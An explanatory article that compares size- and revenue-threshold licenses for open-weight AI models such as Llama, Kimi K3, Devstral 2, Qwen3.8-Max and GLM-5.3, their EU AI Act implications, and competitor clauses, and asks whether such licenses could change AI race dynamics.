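# AI model licenses that restrict large companies, and whether they can change the AI race

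## What is a size-based model license, and what has it to do with an AI race?

A size-based model license lets most people use an AI model for free and sets different terms for companies above a certain number of users or amount of revenue. The best-known example comes from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which has offered a family of language models called Llama for download since 2023. Under the *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024), a company whose products were used by more than 700 million people in the month before the model's release needs a separate license, which Meta may refuse at its sole discretion.

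Other developers have since written threshold clauses, some based on the number of users and some on revenue. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the US companies Google and Meta had moved to Apache 2.0, a standard license with no such clause, while leading Chinese developers, many of whom had used standard licenses in 2025, were adding restrictions.

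Some of the leading AI companies, such as Google, are also among the largest companies in the world. A license that gives large companies worse terms could therefore, in principle, affect who leads in AI and how hard everyone competes for the lead. The size of that effect depends partly on what a developer gives away when it lets people download a model.

### Weights, downloads and accounts

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model, while everyone else can only send requests to a company that has them. Kimi K3, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to The Paper's *Kimi K3全面开源*. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the license restricts what they can do with them.

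When Moonshot released K3 in July 2026, it first offered the model only through its own service. Within days, demand exceeded its computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscribers (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). On July 27, Moonshot published the model's weights (1.56 terabytes). Anyone with enough hardware could then run K3 without dealing with Moonshot (Interconnected, *Kimi’s Tightrope*). People who have the weights can also fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), compress it, or sell access to it, a business that the newer licenses call Model as a Service.

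When people use a model through an account, the provider can enforce its terms of service by closing the account. A downloaded model comes with a license instead. Meta's license takes effect when someone clicks "I Accept" or starts using the files, and if Meta terminates the agreement over a breach, the user must delete the files. But they are on the user's own machines, so Meta can't cut off access itself. It has to find out about the breach and then persuade the user or a court to act.

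The terms for using a developer's models through another company can differ from the license for downloading them. Customers who access Moonshot AI's Kimi models through the data company Databricks may not use the models or their output to build anything that competes with them. The license on the *Kimi-K3* download page has no such ban.

### Why an open-source license cannot have a size limit

Meta called Llama 2 open source when it released the model in July 2023. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the most widely used definition of that term, disagreed in *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source*, citing two of the definition's ten criteria.

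Point 5 of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids a license from discriminating against any person or group. Point 6 forbids it from restricting anyone's use of the program in a specific field of endeavor, such as business or genetic research. According to the notes, Point 5 exists because open source gains most when the widest range of people can contribute, and Point 6 exists because commercial users should feel that they belong.

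These rules exclude even restrictions that many people would applaud. A conforming license may mention export law, but it may not impose export restrictions itself. The University of California, Berkeley, once released an electronic design program under a license that barred the South African police from using it. The ban remained in force after apartheid ended, and everyone who built on the program had to keep it in their own licenses. In discussing Llama, the Initiative argues that nobody can know in advance what a program will be useful for, and that the Linux kernel ended up in medical devices, airplanes and rockets because no license term prevented it.

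Llama 2 failed point 5 of the Open Source Definition because its license restricted large companies, and point 6 because Meta's acceptable-use policy forbade certain applications. Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* reaches the same conclusion about Llama 3. K3's license seems to have similar problems. A company that sells model access and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. This requirement singles out companies by their size and line of business. It also seems to conflict with point 7, which requires that the rights apply to everyone who receives the program, without an additional license.

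Milder clauses are harder to classify. The license for Kimi K2, K3's predecessor, required only that very large products display the name "Kimi K2" on screen. Maffulli (2025) raised that clause on the Initiative's discussion list in *A new kind of badgeware license?*, noting that some people online already thought it incompatible with the definition.

The Initiative's complaint was about the name, which leaves open whether a size limit is a good idea. It wrote that it "does not question" Meta's wish to limit competitive use. Some users may stay away from a model with a size limit, and opinions differ on how many. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the objections came from "open-source purists" and that companies were not turning Llama down over the clause. Brand and Lambert are more concerned about the newer licenses. One of those licenses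 counts the revenue of a company's "affiliates" without defining the word, and they expect that kind of uncertainty to deter adopters.

### Race dynamics and the competitive gap

Race dynamics are the pressure on developers to move faster and spend less on safety because rivals may get ahead. The main worry is that racing leaves too little time to make AI systems safe. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that developers need enough time at each stage to be sure that the systems they build next will not be catastrophic. Having AI systems do safety research helps, but how much time they have to do it still matters.

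A competitive gap is the distance between two developers, usually measured by what their best models can do. *Kimi* (2026), a page by the investment firm Wing VC, reports that in July 2026 K3 scored 57.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark tests, against 59.9 for Claude Fable 5 from the American developer Anthropic. In the previous release cycle, the gap had narrowed by 13 points in three months. Developers whose models are nearly equal can still be far apart in revenue or market share.

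A license that narrows the gap between AI companies does not necessarily slow the race between them. When one company catches up, the leader may speed up for fear of losing its lead. Race models treat this relationship between the gap and the companies' speed formally.

### Three effects a license might have

A size-based license might hold back the leaders, help the companies behind them, or move money from one company to another.

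A license clause can hold back a leading AI company only if it applies to that company and denies it something it wants. Llama 2's clause did poorly on the first condition. *Meta's new A.I. is an open-source breakthrough with fine print* (Robison, 2023) listed the companies that the clause seemed to shut out: Snapchat with 750 million monthly users, TikTok with a projected 834 million, and the Chinese app WeChat. OpenAI's ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million, so on user numbers alone the clause missed OpenAI. K3's clause, which counts revenue, easily covers the big cloud companies, but it exempts internal use. Google's researchers can take K3 apart and study it without asking Moonshot, provided that neither the model nor its output reaches outsiders.

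Smaller companies benefit mostly from the open weights themselves. A startup that could never afford to train K3 can download it, and could do the same under a standard license with no threshold. The clause might also give smaller companies some protection from larger competitors. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), a Chinese overview of the new licenses, compares a startup that earns $19 million a year, all of it from selling model access, with a cloud company that earns billions and has just begun to offer K3. The startup owes Moonshot nothing, while the cloud company needs a deal. Interconnected calls the $20 million line "comically low", since nearly every cloud platform that resells models is already over it. But SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of model output, took in only about $7.7 million in 2025.

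Of the effects these licenses might have, moving money has the most visible evidence so far, though it is evidence of bargaining more than of payment. In August 2026 Moonshot was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they would earn from K3 on their clouds, according to a Reuters report summarized in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). The talks were at an early stage and might have come to nothing. Huxiu judged that month that the new licenses had got the cloud companies to negotiate but had not yet produced significant revenue that any financial report confirmed.

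Thirty percent would take most of a host's gross margin on serving open models, which Wing VC puts at roughly 40 to 45 percent of revenue. A host that paid Moonshot in full would keep only 10 to 15 percent, so it would probably raise its prices or lose interest. Moonshot is only a few points behind the leaders and could spend the money on training its next model, so a clause that raised a lot of money might speed up the race.

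### What licensors say they want

Money is the reason companies give most often for these licenses. A week after releasing Llama 2, Zuckerberg told investors that Meta should get "some portion of the revenue" when companies like Microsoft, Amazon or Google resell the model, though probably not much in the near term, according to The Star's *Meta to charge cloud providers for AI tech* (2023). By 2025 his emphasis had shifted to having a say in how the largest companies use the model. He told Patel that Meta was "generally not trying to stop people from using the model" but wanted those companies, including Apple, to talk to Meta first. Shortly before K3's license came out, Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, argued that a top model can command a reasonable commercial price and that open or Chinese models do not have to be cheap, as Hong Kong Economic Journal's *月之暗面回應三大爭議*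 reported.

The Chinese developer MiniMax was unusually frank about why it restricted its models. The license for its M2.7 model banned all commercial use without permission, whatever the user's size. For the next model, M3, the company switched to a $20 million revenue threshold. Ryan Lee of MiniMax defended the M2.7 license to angry users by citing "business sustainability" and the company's reputation. He said other companies were hosting badly compressed versions of its models, or even different models, under MiniMax's name, and people who tried them blamed MiniMax. Lee added that some colleagues had not wanted to release the weights at all. The realistic alternative to a restrictive license may therefore sometimes be a closed model, which makes these licenses harder to judge.

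Outsiders have mostly had to infer that these licenses are meant to keep rivals out. Rajesh Kandaswamy, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Robison that Meta's clause seemed designed to stop large competitors from benefiting from Meta's work. Meta declined to comment. The Llama 2 license is better evidence, because in it Meta forbade everyone, large or small, to use the model or its output to improve any other large language model.

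Terms against misuse also usually apply regardless of a company's size. Meta's acceptable-use policy, for example, binds students and banks alike. One recent exception is the license for GLM-5.3. Its Chinese maker, Zhipu, requires companies that sell model access and have more than $10 billion in group revenue to pass its security review before any commercial use. Zhipu decides what the review covers, so it could use the clause to check safety or to bring the largest cloud companies into a negotiation.

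No licensor appears to have said publicly that it hoped a size clause would slow an AI race, and no researcher appears to have proposed a user or revenue threshold for that purpose. By contrast, The Paper reported that Moonshot, in announcing K3's weights, said it hoped to speed up the spread of frontier AI and promote research toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities.

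The closest proposal is *A Viral License for AI Safety*, which borrows from the GPL, a software license that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same terms. Under the proposed license, developers could build on shared code and models only if they committed to a set of safety practices, and everything they made would carry the same requirement. A "windfall clause" would also take effect once a company became successful enough, which resembles a size threshold. But the license is meant to make the first AGI system safer, and its terms would bind small developers as well as large ones. The plan also depends on AI research building on openly shared work, which is a weaker assumption now that the leading American developers keep their model weights private.

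People who think access to models can slow the race tend to want rivals to have more of it. In July 2026 Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", in a post that Interconnects' *Kimi K3* discusses. According to cloudmagazin (2026), the reasoning is that if a free model soon matches every expensive one, a lead no longer brings in much revenue, and investors have less reason to pay for the next training run. OpenAI sells closed models and so has a stake in the argument, but the mechanism is plausible. If the mechanism holds, a threshold clause weakens the slowing effect, because a host that owes Moonshot 30 percent has to charge more for K3, which puts less pressure on closed developers' prices.

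*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that leading developers give competitors access even to their unreleased models. Each developer would then have less reason to invest in frontier coding ability, since its rivals would share the benefit, and none could easily pull far ahead. On this view, a license clause that shuts out a large rival gives it more reason to build its own model.

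## Which licenses single out large companies, and how do the clauses work?

Meta, Alibaba, Mistral AI, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu have all released models under licenses with threshold clauses. Several of the clauses use the same figure, $20 million, but apply to very different companies. A firm that earns a steady $60 million a year can use Mistral's Devstral 2 for free, because Mistral's threshold is monthly. The same firm would need an agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3, because Moonshot's threshold is annual.

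### Llama: one count, before the release

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) requires a company to request a license from Meta if the products of the company and its affiliates had more than 700 million monthly active users (MAU) in the calendar month before Llama 2's release. The company has no rights under the agreement until Meta grants that license. Meta released Llama 2 on July 18, 2023, so the month that counts is June 2023. Meta kept this clause through Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, but the month changed with each new version. For Llama 3.2, released on September 25, 2024, it is August 2024.

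The count covers all of a company's products, whether or not they use Llama. A company whose messaging app had 800 million users in June 2023 needs Meta's permission to run Llama 2, even in its accounting department. Revenue is irrelevant, so an oil company with hundreds of billions of dollars in sales and no popular app can use the model for free.

Meta counts users only for June 2023, so the clause never applies to a company that passes the threshold later. OpenAI was far below it when Llama 2 came out, and remains outside the clause even though it reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025. A company that was over the threshold in June 2023 and then lost most of its users would still need Meta's permission. Meta could bring newly large companies under the clause only by releasing another model, and even then those companies could keep using the old one.

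It's harder to tell how the Llama 3.2 license applies after a takeover. Suppose a startup builds its product on Llama 3.2, and a company with a billion users buys the startup in 2026. The startup had few users in August 2024, but its new parent had far more than 700 million. Meta counts the users of a licensee's affiliates, but the license doesn't define "affiliates" or specify whether they are the ones a company had on the release date or the ones it has now.

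Llama's threshold doesn't apply to a company that receives the model from another licensee inside an "integrated end user product". A giant social network could therefore buy customer-service software that runs on Llama without asking Meta, even though it would need permission to download Llama and build the same software itself.

### Counting one product at a time

Alibaba set a much lower user threshold for its Qwen2.5-72B model. Under Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement*, anyone who uses the model commercially in a product or service with more than 100 million monthly active users must request a license. The threshold applies to "your product or service", not to everything a company and its affiliates offer, so a company with a billion users elsewhere could apparently put Qwen into a small new app without requesting a license.

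Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, also applies its thresholds to each product, but it requires much less. The *Modified MIT License* (2025) adds one condition to the MIT License, a short standard license that lets people do almost anything with software as long as they keep the copyright notice. A commercial product that uses K2 must prominently display "Kimi K2" on its user interface if it has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. The company behind the product doesn't have to pay or ask permission. Moonshot kept the condition for Kimi K2.5 and changed only the name to display, as the programmer Simon Willison noted.

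Even this short clause is hard to apply in some cases. In a July 2025 post to the Open Source Initiative's discussion list, Moming Duan gave the example of a developer who uses Kimi to clean a dataset and then trains a separate model on it. It isn't clear whether Kimi "is used for" the resulting product. Duan also asked how to count users when the license allows sublicensing. A company that passes the model on to hundreds of app makers may not know how many people use those apps.

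### Devstral 2: no rights above $20 million a month

The broadest revenue clause is in the *Modified MIT License* (2025) that the French developer Mistral AI uses for its coding model Devstral 2. The license removes every right from a company whose "global consolidated monthly revenue" exceeded $20 million in the preceding month. Consolidated revenue combines a parent company's sales with those of its subsidiaries. A company above the limit can use the model on Mistral's own servers or ask for a commercial license, which Mistral may refuse at its sole discretion.

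The Devstral 2 license has no exception for internal use or research, and it counts the revenue of a user's employer. Read literally, it forbids a software engineer at a large bank to run the model at home for a hobby project.

Mistral's revenue test resets every month, which produces odd results for seasonal businesses. A toy seller that takes in $15 million in most months and $40 million in December would lose its rights in January and regain them in February. The license is also carelessly drafted in places. It refers to "this restriction in (b)" but has no part (b).

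### Clauses for companies that sell model access

The licenses of 2026 mostly concern a narrower group of companies, those that run a model on their own servers and sell access to it. Moonshot AI's license for Kimi K3 calls this business "Model as a Service" and defines it as letting outsiders run or fine-tune a language model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data". The definition excludes finished products in which the model only powers particular features, such as a travel app with a built-in trip planner. It also excludes services that just relay requests to models hosted by someone else. OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects developers to many model hosts, seems to qualify for this second exclusion.

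A company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it or an affiliate runs a Model as a Service business and their combined revenue exceeds $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. TMTPost's *免费的代价* (2026), a Chinese article on why developers have begun to charge for open models, says the $20 million refers to revenue from model services, but the license counts the group's "aggregate revenue" and sets no such limit. A large steelmaker that sold a few thousand dollars' worth of model access would therefore need an agreement, because its steel sales count toward the $20 million.

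A group that meets both tests needs an agreement before it uses K3 "for any commercial purpose", even if its model business doesn't involve K3. A cloud company that sold access only to other models would still have to negotiate to use K3 in its photo app. Because the license refers to "any" twelve consecutive months, a host that passed $20 million in 2025 and then shrank would probably still need an agreement. Under Mistral's clause, by contrast, a company regains its rights as soon as its revenue falls.

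Mistral and Moonshot both set a $20 million threshold, but Mistral's is monthly and Moonshot's is yearly, so Mistral's is twelve times looser, at $240 million a year. A host that earns $5 million every month, or $60 million a year, is at a quarter of Mistral's threshold and three times Moonshot's.

The license doesn't set a price for companies that exceed its threshold. Moonshot has reportedly sought a share of up to 30 percent from large cloud companies, but that figure comes from negotiations.

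K3's license also keeps K2's display rule, with the same two thresholds. Neither the display rule nor the agreement requirement applies to internal use, or to K3 accessed through Moonshot's own products or its "certified inference partners". The second exemption gives certified hosts a selling point, because a large company that gets K3 from one of them doesn't have to put the model's name on its product, though it might have to if it ran K3 itself. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that Moonshot no longer calls the license a modified MIT License and consistently describes K3 as "open weight", not open source.

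Alibaba's license restricts some companies that K3's clause does not. The license for its largest downloadable model, Qwen3.8-Max, covers businesses that offer Model as a Service or an "AI work assistant", according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*. A business in either category needs a separate license if its aggregate revenue exceeds $50 million over any twelve consecutive months. The maker of a coding assistant could probably use K3 without a separate agreement, because it sells a finished product with the model inside, but it would need one for Qwen3.8-Max if its revenue exceeded $50 million. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba left some features out of the download, so the published weights handle only text and lack the million-token context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). It also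 reports that Alibaba requires attribution above the same two thresholds that Moonshot uses for its display requirement.

MiniMax M3, released in June 2026, has a license threshold of $20 million in yearly revenue per product, TMTPost reports. Above that, a company needs an agreement with MiniMax. A conglomerate with ten products that each earned $15 million would stay below the threshold, despite earning $150 million in total. Smaller commercial users must still label their products "Built with MiniMax M3" and send the company a one-time notice, so M3's license is stricter than K3's for a small startup.

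Zhipu's GLM-5.3 has by far the highest revenue threshold, $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months, which is 500 times K3's. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the license defines Model as a Service much as Moonshot's does. Zhipu must determine the scope and method of its security review "reasonably". A company could cite that word to contest unreasonable demands, but the clause sets no deadline and lists no criteria.

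Zhipu delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights out of concern about the model's hacking abilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A review of the largest hosts could help, since they could make the model available to many people. But a criminal group or a host with $9 billion in revenue can download the weights without any review.

Moonshot published the weights of a newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) calls it an open-source model and explains that in AI the term mainly means open weights. The label doesn't show which license applies, and the article doesn't mention one. K3.1 Pro's terms may differ from K3's, since Moonshot changed its terms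 considerably between K2 and K3.

### The clauses side by side

The table leaves out the display and attribution rules in the licenses for K3, Qwen3.8-Max and MiniMax M3. "Sellers" are companies that sell access to models.

| License | Threshold | Whose size counts | When | What a company over the line must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 to 4 | 700 million MAU | The company and its affiliates | Once, in the month before release | Get a license, which Meta may refuse |
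| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 million MAU | The product or service | Ongoing | Request a license from Alibaba |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | 100 million MAU or $20 million a month | The product or service | Ongoing | Display the model's name |
| Devstral 2 | $20 million a month | The company, consolidated | The preceding month | Get a license, which Mistral may refuse |
| MiniMax M3 | $20 million a year | The product or service | Yearly | Reach an agreement with MiniMax |
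| Kimi K3 | $20 million a year, sellers only | The company and its affiliates | Any 12 consecutive months | Reach an agreement with Moonshot |
| Qwen3.8-Max | $50 million a year, sellers and AI work assistants only | The business's aggregate revenue | Any 12 consecutive months | Get a license from Alibaba |
| GLM-5.3 | $10 billion a year, sellers only | The company and its affiliates | Any 12 consecutive months | Pass Zhipu's security review |

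If a license doesn't count affiliates, a large company could set up a small subsidiary to take it. But Meta, Moonshot and Zhipu don't define "affiliate", so it is unclear, for example, whether a startup that is 30 percent owned by a cloud company has to add that company's revenue to its own. Brand and Lambert point out that the Chinese version of GLM-5.3's license uses a term for affiliated parties that Chinese law does define, so the two versions might not cover the same companies. Mistral refers instead to consolidated revenue, which accountants know how to calculate, but a small subsidiary could argue that its own consolidated revenue leaves out its parent's.

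Most of the licenses also cover modified versions of the model, so a large company can't avoid the threshold by paying a small one to fine-tune the weights slightly and then using the result. Mistral's restriction covers any derivative, "whether provided by Mistral AI or by a third party", and the K2, K3 and GLM-5.3 clauses all mention derivative works. Meta requires anyone who passes on a derivative of Llama to include the license, which contains the threshold. Alibaba's older license is less clear, because it lets people offer their modified versions on different terms as long as their own use complies with the agreement.

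Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs, is a more doubtful case. The new model contains none of the original weights, and neither Moonshot nor Mistral says whether it counts as a derivative.

### Four companies under four licenses

Four invented companies show how much depends on the details.

- **The startup** makes a writing app with two million users and earns $6 million a year.
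- **The host** sells access to open-weight models and earns $60 million a year, or $5 million a month.
- **The retailer** earns $30 billion a year, has 80 million online shoppers a month, and wants a shopping assistant on its website. It doesn't sell model access.
- **The cloud provider** earns $100 billion a year, sells model access, and belongs to a group whose apps already had more than a billion users in August 2024.

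| | Llama 3.2 | Devstral 2 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Host | Free | Free | Needs an agreement | Free |
| Retailer | Free | Needs a license | Free, but may have to display the name | Free |
| Cloud provider | Needs a license | Needs a license | Needs an agreement | Needs a security review |

All four licenses restrict the cloud provider but not the startup, except that Meta requires anyone who offers a product containing Llama 3.2 to display a "Built with Llama" label. The licenses differ in how they treat the two companies in between.

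The host is 500 times smaller than the retailer, yet K3's license restricts it more. Moonshot is concerned with companies that sell what it sells. Mistral's clause has the opposite effect because it applies regardless of what a company does. The retailer can't use Devstral 2 even to help its own programmers, while the host can sell access to the model in competition with Mistral.

The retailer's obligations under K3's license depend on what counts as the product. If the product is the whole shopping site, with $2.5 billion in monthly revenue, the site must display "Kimi K3". If it is only the assistant, which is free and can't have more than 80 million users, the assistant probably doesn't have to. The retailer could avoid the question by getting K3 through a certified host.

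If the retailer began selling model access to its suppliers, even on a small scale, it would then need an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 in its shopping assistant and a security review from Zhipu before using GLM-5.3. Amazon is in roughly this situation because its shopping business belongs to the same group as one of the world's largest clouds.

If the host's monthly revenue rose to $25 million, it would lose its rights to Devstral 2 the following month. GLM-5.3 would stay free until the host's revenue was more than thirty times that. Llama 3.2 would stay free however large the host became, unless someone with a huge audience bought the host.

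### From Llama to Kimi: how the terms moved

Custom licenses were common in 2023 and 2024, and Llama's and Qwen's were among the best known. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used a custom license for its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT License in January 2025. Brand and Lambert say that decision led many Chinese developers to adopt MIT or Apache 2.0 that year.

In 2026, Google and Meta moved to the permissive Apache 2.0 license, while MiniMax, Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu attached thresholds to their most capable open models. Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 and its earlier models under the MIT License, which has no such threshold.

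The American half of the reversal is smaller than it sounds. Google's earlier Gemma licenses restricted certain uses, not large users, so Google had no size threshold to give up. Meta had one, but a new license for new models doesn't change the old terms, and Meta's developer site still publishes the Llama 3.2 agreement with the 700 million clause. Google also has less need of a license to protect its strongest models, the Gemini series, because it doesn't publish their weights.

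The French company Mistral also set a threshold in its license for Devstral 2, which it released in December 2025, after Kimi K2 and before the stricter Chinese licenses of 2026.

TMTPost explains the Chinese developers' license choices by how they earn money. By the middle of 2026, Chinese models handled more than 60 percent of the traffic on OpenRouter, but their developers' revenue had not kept up. When a customer uses an open-weight model on another company's servers, that company collects the money. On this account, Zhipu could release a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, under the MIT License because it earned 86.5 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from its own platform. It expects the free model to attract developers who will later pay for the official service. Moonshot relies more on outside hosts, so it needs a clause that makes them pay.

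That explanation doesn't fit the numbers very well. According to the same article, more than 70 percent of Moonshot's revenue comes from its API, through which developers pay to use its models. Moonshot is therefore in much the same position as Zhipu, which itself added a threshold to the full-size GLM-5.3.

Model size is a better predictor of whether a license restricts large companies. Zhipu restricted GLM-5.3 but not the Flash version. Alibaba restricted Qwen3.8-Max but released the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B under Apache 2.0. Mistral had already split its releases this way, putting the revenue clause on a 123-billion-weight model and releasing the related 24-billion-weight model under Apache 2.0 (Willison, 2025, *Devstral 2*). These developers seem to use their small models to win users and to reserve thresholds for the models that a large host could make serious money from.

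A new threshold doesn't always make a model less available than it would otherwise have been. Brand and Lambert were surprised that Alibaba had begun to release its largest Qwen models at all. Qwen3.8-Max has a more complicated license than Qwen2.5-72B, but nearly everyone is better off than if the model were closed. That includes large companies that want to run it internally, if Alibaba's terms allow that as Moonshot's do.

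The freely licensed models limit what developers can demand for the restricted ones. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3-Flash scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, almost the same as K3's score in July. A single index may not capture differences that matter to customers, and some will ask for K3 by name. But a cloud company that dislikes Moonshot's terms can offer a strong Chinese model without signing an agreement with anyone.

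### What a threshold costs under the EU AI Act

In Europe, a licensor that sets a threshold can lose a legal exemption. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models but waives some of these duties for models under a free and open-source license. Providers of such models don't have to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give a standard set of information to companies that build on the model, or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data.

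The European Commission explained which licenses qualify in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. To qualify, a license must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model without paying. Terms that disqualify a license include a ban on commercial use, restrictions triggered by the number of users, and a requirement to get a separate commercial license for particular uses. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but they indicate how the Commission will apply the law.

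Llama's 700 million clause is plainly a limit based on the number of users, which the AI Act doesn't accept. K3's clause depends on revenue, but it very probably fails too because it requires particular companies to get a separate agreement before any commercial use. Devstral 2's very probably fails as well, since it withdraws all rights from companies above a certain size. Kimi K2's has a better claim to qualify, because the Act accepts licenses that require users to credit the original developer, and displaying a name on screen is a form of credit. The Commission might still object that only large users have to display it.

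For the largest models, however, the exemption is probably out of reach whatever the license says. It doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes such risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations for each active weight and each token (a word or piece of a word). The full name of Alibaba's largest model, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, indicates 95 billion active weights, meaning the ones that the model uses for any given token. People's Daily gives a figure of 36 trillion training tokens for an earlier model based on Qwen. With that much data, the calculation for Qwen3.8-Max is:

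6 × 95 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁵

That is about twice the limit, so Alibaba would gain nothing under this part of the Act by dropping its threshold. The same calculation for Qwen3.8-27B gives about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below the limit, and that model already has an Apache 2.0 license. Alibaba therefore loses little or nothing in Europe by licensing its large and small models differently, whether or not it had the AI Act in mind.

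A revenue threshold in a license adds legal duties mainly for mid-sized models. Devstral 2 has 123 billion weights and would stay below the limit if Mistral trained it on less than about 13.6 trillion tokens. The revenue clause would then require Mistral to produce documentation that it could skip under an Apache license. For a company that already sells models to businesses, this is mostly paperwork, but the EU's AI Office has had full power to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, according to TMTPost.

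## Which terms shut out competitors or particular uses?

A company below every size threshold may still have no right to use a model the way it wants. Some developers forbid anyone to build a rival with their models. Others refuse companies because of who owns them or where they are based, and most forbid particular uses, such as harassment or disinformation. Developers attach these terms both to downloadable weights and to models available only through an account.

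### Bans on training a rival

Developers write competitor clauses mainly to prevent distillation, which costs a rival far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

Meta's Llama 3 license banned people from using the model or its output to improve any language model other than Llama 3 and models derived from it. A student who generated practice questions with Llama 3 and used them to train a small, unrelated language model would have breached the license, just as Google would have by doing the same.

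Llama 3.1's license dropped the ban in July 2024, three months after Llama 3 came out. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* marks the changes between the two texts. The newer license lets anyone train another model on Llama 3.1's output. That model's name must begin with "Llama" only if they distribute it or make it available.

The naming rule may deter frontier developers almost as much as the ban did. OpenAI was under the 700 million threshold and could have trained its next model on Llama's answers, but it would probably not have wanted to sell the result under a name like Llama-GPT. Smaller developers, who often want the association with a well-known model, gained much more from the change.

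Elon Musk's company xAI published the weights of its Grok 2 model in August 2025, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2*. The license has no size threshold, but it still forbids using the model, its derivatives or its outputs to train or improve any other general-purpose AI model (xAI, 2025). Fine-tuning Grok 2 itself is allowed. However, the license's section on ownership states that the agreement places no restrictions on any use of the outputs, so a company that distilled Grok 2 could cite that section against the ban.

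OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had competitor clauses in their 2025 terms of service. OpenAI barred customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Google had a similar rule for developers who used its Gemini models. Anthropic's wider ban covered competing products and services as well as the training of competing models.

The word "compete" is hard to apply to companies that sell many kinds of products. Anthropic sells a coding assistant, so a startup whose own coding assistant runs on Claude arguably competes with it, yet many such startups are Anthropic's customers. In practice, a clause this broad lets the developer choose whom to object to. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, studied the policies of 30 developers and found that some developers use them to keep out competitors, while few disclose how they enforce them.

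Competitor clauses and threshold clauses tend to help different companies. Moonshot's threshold for Kimi K3 burdens large cloud companies, but the license lets rival developers study the model and learn from its output. A competitor clause protects companies whose models are worth copying, so if it works, the leaders keep their lead for longer.

### Shut out by owner or address

Anthropic's terms have long barred customers in certain countries, including China. Some Chinese companies used Claude anyway through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to organizations whose ownership puts them under such a country's control, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions.

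A software firm in Singapore with 20 employees can't use Claude if a Chinese parent holds 60 percent of its shares. If the parent held 40 percent, the firm would fall below the ownership threshold, though Anthropic could still argue that the parent controls it in some other way. Anthropic's rule is still clearer than the size clauses, which don't define "affiliates."

Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-owned companies the first time a US AI company had limited sales to China. Geographic limits already existed, so only the ownership test was new. Anthropic's two main reasons were that Chinese law can compel companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, and that those companies could use Claude to improve their own models, including through distillation. The second reason makes the rule partly a competitor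 clause, but the rule also excludes Chinese-owned companies that don't develop AI.

Under its acceptable-use policy for Llama 4, Meta does not license the family's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, to individuals who live in the European Union or companies with their principal place of business there. Llama 4's main models are all multimodal, so the exclusion covers nearly the whole family. Meta had earlier held back multimodal models, blaming Europe's unpredictable regulation.

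Under the Llama 4 license, a French startup can't download the model and build a photo-search app with it. An American company can build the app and sell it in France, because people in the EU may still use products that contain Llama 4. This term leaves the French startup worse off than an American company with 600 million users, whereas a size threshold favors smaller companies.

### OpenAI loses its access to Claude

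In the clearest case of one frontier developer enforcing a competitor clause against another, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, Wired reported on August 1, 2025. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with OpenAI's own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of GPT-5's release, and called this a direct violation of its terms.

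OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems is standard in the industry and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The two companies agreed that competitors may do some testing but disagreed about how much is acceptable. If a developer learns from a test that a rival's model writes better code, it will presumably try to improve its own model.

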